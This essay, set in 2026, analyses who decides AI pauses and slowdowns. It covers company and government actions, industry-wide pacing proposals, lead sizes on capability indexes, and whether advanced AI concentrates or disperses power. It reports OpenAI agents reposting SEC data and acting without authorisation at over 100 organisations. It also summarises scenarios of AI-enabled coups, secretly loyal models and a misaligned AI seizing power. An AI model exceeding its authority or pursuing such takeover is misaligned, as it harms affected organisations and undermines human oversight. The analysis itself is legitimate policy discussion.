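They also show that public statements can be a poor guide to whether companies follow one another. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had halted its external cyber evaluations almost four weeks earlier. The measures differed, since Anthropic's concerned testing and OpenAI's concerned training, but a reader that day would have thought the companies were further apart than they were.

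### No meeting in Canberra

Some of the year's incidents did not lead to a meeting in time for one to help. The online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June. OpenAI knew about the breach in August, but the Australian government did not receive a report until September. For up to three months, ministers in Canberra could not decide how to respond because they did not know about it.

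Participants in RAND's exercises receive a briefing on schedule, but here somebody at a foreign company first had to notice the breach, recognise that it was serious and report it. Even after OpenAI knew, it was under little pressure to hurry, because no attack was spreading and no launch date was approaching. A deadline can push people into a bad choice, but without one they may put off even a simple task such as telling the victim.

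American agencies also waited. The incidents on federal websites happened in the summer, and OpenAI disclosed them on 25 September. In one case, its agents found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The commission said the agents had not reached anything confidential. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each organisation then had to decide what to do about passwords and customers, and whether to tell the public. No single committee could have made those decisions, and most of the people making them had no say over how OpenAI trains its models.

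### Calls to slow down together

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies wanted a wider slowdown and signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that by 19 August the leading companies had joined the letter and adopted the word "pacing", which it considered rather anodyne, for what they were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models first to selected partners and delaying others, but neither company was stopping.

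OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision in November 2023 by threatening to leave. A slowdown across several competing companies is much harder to win that way, because researchers who resign from one in protest would probably get their best offers from another.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moved, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right".

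Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Events that year gave his view some support, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all delayed something without a joint agreement. But each company delayed because of concerns about its own model or its own security, and none promised to wait because a competitor had found a danger that they might all share.

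Altman's promise covered the parts of Amodei's proposal that were easy to accept. A company can let an evaluator in without asking its rivals, and can still keep training. To coordinate the pace of development, companies would have to agree on which models to slow down, for how long, and how to check for cheating. Any large developer could spoil the agreement by staying out. The White House accord of 29 September left the pace to each company.

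A few days before the accord, Trump had ruled out a government slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. His administration had been willing to suspend one company's models in a day and had helped hold back another's, but he rejected a general slowdown even while the heads of two leading companies were asking for one.

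### The decisions compared

| Decision | Who decided | How many people | Deadline | First signal to decision | Who outside had to act | Did other firms follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government cuts ties with Anthropic, 27 February | Trump and Hegseth, after Amodei refused their terms | Unknown | 5:01 p.m. on Friday, set by Hegseth | Months of talks, then three days | Federal agencies and military contractors | No; its peers already supplied the military network |
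| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Trump, with advice from officials | At least eight officials involved | 90 minutes, set by officials | About a day, or weeks if the NSA's earlier worries count | Anthropic | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was soon on hold too |
| Lifting of those controls, 30 June | Lutnick, after several agencies approved | Unknown | None known | 18 days after the controls began | Anthropic | Not applicable |
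| OpenAI begins stopping its agents, 19 July | OpenAI staff | Unknown | None | About eight weeks from late May; under a day from the alert | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations, 23 July | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the breaches went back to April | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's first training pause; largest run restarts 28 August | OpenAI | Unknown | None known | Unknown; OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | Nobody | Anthropic said its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary |
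| OpenAI slows Astra's release, 7 August | OpenAI | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Nobody; OpenAI informed the government | Meta also delayed a model, at an unknown date |
| OpenAI's second training pause, announced 25 September | OpenAI | Unknown | None known | Five days at most | Nobody | Unknown |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | OpenAI | Unknown | Launch planned for October | Unknown | Nobody | Unknown |
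| Response to the Medicare portal breach | Nobody in time | None known | None | The government heard about three months after the breach | OpenAI had to tell the government | Not applicable |
| Slowdown across the industry | Nobody | None | None | No decision | Every leading developer, and probably several governments | Not applicable |

OpenAI and Anthropic could act within days once the right people knew of a problem, because they controlled the models, the computers and the staff. The government acted just as quickly on Anthropic's two models, because a single company could switch them off. The decision in the last row required agreement among several companies, and quick action inside one company did nothing to bring the others to agree.

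The many unknowns in the third column also matter. The Fable 5 decision is well documented largely because the White House and Anthropic were in open conflict and people on both sides talked to reporters. When OpenAI pauses its own training, no opponent has a reason to describe the meeting. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their 91-page report therefore covers how the agents behaved on those days, but not how OpenAI decided to pause and restart its training later in the summer. Two executives may have made that decision themselves, or it may have passed through a dozen teams. Such meetings can go unrecorded for a long time, as Kennedy's smaller meeting on the evening of 27 October 1962 did when it stayed out of the histories for years.

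## Will more capable AI concentrate decisions or spread them?

In 2026 the executives of OpenAI or Anthropic could stop their own company's work within days, but nobody could stop the whole industry's. More capable AI could let one company pull so far ahead that its leaders in effect decide for everyone, or it could become so common that no single group's decision matters much. The outcome depends mainly on how close the leading companies stay to one another, whether AI speeds up its own development, and whether governments can enforce a limit on many developers at once. For now the leading companies are close together, so a crisis committee at any one of them has little power over the others.

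### Why power might concentrate

The simplest argument for concentration is financial. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the cost keeps growing. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The company with the best model can also earn the most from it and buy more chips for the next one. If that continues, fewer companies will be able to afford each generation. The exercise Intelligence Rising has only two company teams, a choice its designers justified with much the same reasoning.

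High costs keep most organisations out, but they don't determine which of the few that can pay will lead. Companies that follow the leaders can also spend much less. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5 the previous summer. Kimi scored less than two points below GPT-5 on Epoch's index of AI ability. Grok 4, from xAI, scored slightly lower than Kimi after using perhaps 80 times as much computing. Epoch labels its computing estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but the pattern would disappear only if they were far too high.

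AI research could also concentrate decisions. A company could use its best model to develop a better one, which would then do research faster still. The AI Futures Project expects this loop to begin within about ten years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to sceptics, points out that an AI company needs no outside customer for this loop and can put a new model to work on research the day it finishes training. People outside the company might not know how far ahead it was.

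Governments could also concentrate decisions by taking control of AI development. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who oppose this, explain its appeal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A president can restrict a company by order, but protecting hospitals, schools and power grids from AI-assisted attacks requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, which are difficult to get in the American system. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that build the technology, which many people find satisfying. A frightened government may therefore leave decisions to a small group because the alternatives are slow, even if the group can't do the job well.

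*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and his co-authors, argues that AI could make it easier for a few people to seize power. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Once AI can do their jobs, a few people could take power without them. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Executives might secretly train a model to obey them and then sell it to the army. Or a small group might have sole use of an AI that is much better at planning and hacking than anything its opponents have.

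People have often limited what a small group can do by refusing to cooperate, as when OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. If AI agents did most of OpenAI's research, the board or the chief executive could ignore such a threat much more easily.

One reader replied in an online discussion of the paper that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power. They would have to trust their AI systems with the takeover, and could hardly recruit other people to supervise those systems. Power would still concentrate, but perhaps in the AI rather than the plotters. The plotters would also need better AI than everyone else. If the army, the courts and rival companies had systems just as good, they could use them to detect or resist the plot.

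### Why it might spread

The best-known case for dispersion is Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). It describes four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent a new AI method, developers build useful products with it, people and organisations decide to use those products, and the technology spreads as firms, laws and habits adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most benefits and harms to come from using AI, so the release of a model only begins a long series of decisions by other people.

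Electricity is the main precedent for slow adoption in "AI as Normal Technology". For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. The software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. A study from August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

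The AI Futures Project answers the claim that AI adoption is slow by arguing that the boldest users set the pace, and that hospitals are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their employers. This is a good reply, but it gives little support to the idea that decisions will concentrate in a crisis committee, because thousands of doctors were each deciding for themselves when to use a chatbot.

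Its better reply is that only a few adopters matter: the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and in their 2026 essay they accept that an attacker can do harm without first going through slow organisational change. Their argument is therefore persuasive about jobs and economic growth but much less reassuring about hacking, war and research inside an AI company, the subjects that committees in AI stories usually meet to discuss.

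Dispersion could also go badly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people might lose control through a great many ordinary choices:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work.
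3. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and people lose influence along with it.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against any law that would slow them down.
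6. People may end up unable to direct resources or change what happens, perhaps even to secure what they need to live.

In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. People therefore help determine both what the economy produces and what purposes it serves. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

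This process can happen without an AI plotting against anyone or a group of leaders making a terrible decision. A manager who hands purchasing to an AI because her competitors have done so, as in Andrew Critch's story of automated companies, isn't choosing to end human control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even people who notice the trend may be unable to stop it, because the means of resisting it, such as the law and public opinion, are also coming under AI's influence. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

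Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect competition to discourage poorly controlled AI, because it will make too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, came out ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then closed. But a car crash is easy to see, and a regulator can punish the company responsible. When a firm gradually hands its decisions to AI and makes more money, there is no similar event to investigate, so the example is better evidence that markets can discourage accidents than that they will keep people in charge.

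*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges a different assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence declines. If AI badly damaged the economy or the political system, it might also cut off the money, electricity and public tolerance that AI companies need to build the next model.

### A long run of accidents

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, describes a future with no decisive moment of either kind. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become persistent, much as cyberattacks and industrial accidents are now. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are "normal" because small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly affects the next part, there is little time to understand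 the problem before it spreads. Safety devices reduce such accidents but can't eliminate them. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that are already complex and tightly coupled, and in a 2026 Deloitte survey only one in five firms said it had a mature way of governing such agents.

Jackson argues that countries should judge themselves by AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents. On that measure, the first country to build very advanced AI could still fall behind. In an invented example, the leader gains ten units of benefit a year and loses four to accidents. A rival starts a year later, gains the same ten and loses only two. The rival catches up four years after the leader started, and then moves ahead.

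If this is right, the choice between racing and waiting matters less than the committee scene suggests, and many other choices matter more. Jackson wants individuals, firms, infrastructure operators, towns, states and national governments all to prepare for AI incidents, as they once prepared for air raids and terrorism. But he deliberately limits his paper to futures between great abundance and catastrophe, so it offers no evidence that catastrophe won't happen. He also compares AI incidents to fires, some of which are very large from the start. A country that handles many small incidents well might still need its president and cabinet for a large one.

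### How close are the leading companies?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

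These figures are for individual models. Companies hold the lead for longer because their new models sometimes beat their own previous ones. In the Epoch AI series of record-setting reasoning models, o1 replaced another OpenAI model, o1-mini, so OpenAI led for more than six months, from September 2024 until Google passed it at the end of March 2025. That is about twice as long as o1 itself held the record, but it is still a short time to settle the future of a technology.

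The scores from the spring of 2026 were close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Since the frontier has been advancing by about 14 points a year, all four companies were within four months of each other. Epoch's margin of error for each model covers at least ten points, so readers can't reliably tell from the index which model was best.

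Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months, or eight points, since January. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. Four months may be too low, because at 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The true lag is probably between four and eight months. The extra time would help a government, but in less than a year anyone could still download a model as capable as the ones leading companies sell today.

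The index covers few models that companies keep private. The models behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, were never meant for release. A company could have a large private lead while its public products looked ordinary, or its rivals could have equally good private models.

### Could a small lead become a large one?

If research sped up, a lead of the same number of months would mean a larger gap in capability. At 14 points a year, a one-month lead is worth about 1.2 points. If AI made research ten times faster, the same lead would be worth about 12 points, which is more than the present gap between closed and open-weight models. A rival on the same path would still reach the leader's level only a month later. But during that month the leader would have a much better AI than anyone else, and might use it to find security holes in other people's systems or to win contracts that its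 rivals needed.

The lead, measured in months, would also grow if rivals couldn't follow the same path, perhaps because the leader had bought most of the available chips. It would shrink if rivals stole the leader's model or trained their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed the evidence for faster research. AI clearly does a growing share of the work. Given the same amount of time, Anthropic's models now far outperform people on a task that involves speeding up AI training. In another Anthropic project, on an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97 per cent in roughly the time that two human researchers took to improve it by 23 per cent. The comparison included only two people, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general. In a simple forecasting model by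 METR, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

There is much less evidence that progress as a whole has sped up. Anthropic's own measurements put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, and its index of the best models has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Anthropic knows its models better than anyone outside, but it chose its own tests and has an interest in the result. Epoch also has some evidence that AI still lacks one of a researcher's important skills. In July, it saw little sign that models learned from their mistakes when they played a complicated board game repeatedly.

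A steady trend now is only weak evidence about what would happen near full automation. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, so most of the gain would come at the very end. Real research may never behave like this, because experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is, and IFP thinks full automation might only keep progress on its current trend.

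Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, but replies that growth can be smooth and still become extremely fast. Both sides can therefore accept the data for 2026 and still disagree about the last stage of that growth, which nobody has yet observed.

### What it would take to limit everyone

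More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed the letter on "pacing" automated AI research, by IFP's count. IFP considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy and suggests a conditional version. Experts would first work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have a reason to move chips and staff from the dangerous research to other work, such as making models safer, preparing society for them or getting existing AI to more users. AI could still improve faster than it does today. Companies could sign up even if they disagree about whether research will ever accelerate, since those who doubt it would expect the threshold never to matter.

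IFP also says that policies should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A threshold therefore has to apply to everyone near it, and somebody has to be able to check compliance. IFP recommends that a consortium of companies and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing, and that one fully verifiable data centre then be built. Intelligence agencies would look for ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. Few of these tools would be ready if a president ordered a worldwide limit tomorrow.

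Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any such system would last long. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and they worked as well as they did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. AI has no exact equivalent, its main techniques are widely known, and other countries can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep an ability from spreading would soon have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, and might even have to restrict researchers' travel. In *AI as Normal Technology* they add that depending on a few approved models is itself dangerous, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere that model is used. They prefer several regulators and many well-defended targets.

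Their objection is strongest against a permanent ban. IFP has in mind a temporary limit on the few companies doing the fastest research. These companies probably need enormous data centres and large supplies of the newest chips, which are much easier to find than a stolen file. IFP also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and the machines that make them, so that American companies stay further ahead and the government has more time to act. This might well make a limit easier to enforce, but it would also leave the most powerful AI in fewer hands, and IFP itself lists concentration of power inside a leading company as a risk of automated research.

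### The same vote in two races

Suppose ten people run the leading AI company, and they vote 6–4 to pause for six months because their newest model may be dangerous. During the pause, they don't release the model or use it for research. Every other developer keeps progressing at the current pace of 14 points a year, and nobody steals the model.

If the nearest rival is a year behind, it starts 14 points short of the dangerous level and is still seven points short six months later. The vote has kept a model that dangerous out of use everywhere for half a year, and the committee could extend the pause for almost six more months before anyone caught up. These ten people are deciding for the whole world, though no voter or government gave them that job. A president who disagreed with them would have to give orders to only one company.

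In another scenario, three rivals are one month behind the company and the best open-weight model is four months behind. Within a month, all three rivals have models as capable as the one the committee is holding back. After four months, anyone with enough computers can run one. When the pause ends, the company is five months behind its rivals. The committee's vote has delayed the first use of such a model by one month, and after that it has mostly changed who sells it.

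| | Nearest rival a year behind | Three rivals a month behind, open-weight model four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | Nobody else has a comparable model | Three other companies have one |
| After four months | Nobody else has one | Anyone with enough computers can run one |
| After six months | The company is still six months ahead | The company is five months behind |
| Delay to the first use of such a model | At least six months | One month |
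| What would hold back everyone for six months | This company's vote | Limits on three more companies within a month, and on open-weight developers within four |

The vote still has some value in the close race. The company's researchers get a month to look for proof that the model is dangerous. If they find it and share it quickly, three other committees can consider it before they have to make the same choice. Customers also avoid any harm that this company's product would have done. And if open-weight models are really eight months behind, as the private tests suggest, none of them reaches the dangerous level during the pause. Officials would then have twice as long to prepare hospitals and power companies, or to negotiate with the open-weight developer's government.

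Self-accelerating research would make the close race harder to judge. Suppose the dangerous model can also do research ten times faster than people. If the committee votes to continue, its company gains almost 12 points before its rivals reach its starting position, which is nearly as good as the year's lead in the other race. If the committee votes to pause, a rival gets the same opportunity a month later. The committee can gain power over the whole field, but only by voting against the pause. The four members in the minority could point this out, and they would probably say that a responsible company should be the one to win.

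### Many committees, none in charge

Decisions about AI can be concentrated in some ways and dispersed in others. A few people may control each leading company while nobody controls all of them, which describes 2026 fairly well. This is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which managers at hospitals and factories decide how to use a model after a company's executives have decided to sell it.

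This arrangement makes a general pause unlikely even if most of the committees are cautious. If four companies decide independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of voting to pause, all four pause only 41 per cent of the time. If each has an even chance, that falls to about 6 per cent. When a single careless developer could cause the harm, the least cautious committee determines everyone's risk.

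Real committees wouldn't vote independently. A frightening accident might persuade all of them to stop, while news that one rival was continuing might persuade the others to continue too. Each could also cite Anthropic's reasoning that a careful company achieves little by pausing alone.

A committee could get more influence by making its decision conditional, for instance by promising to pause if the other three do. Its company would lose little if the others refused, and they could no longer use the excuse that nobody else would stop. But each company would have to believe that the others had really stopped, including in research the public never sees. A threshold agreed in advance would help, and so would IFP's verifiable data centres if somebody built them. The open-weight developer would have to join as well, or the four companies would have only a few months before its next release.
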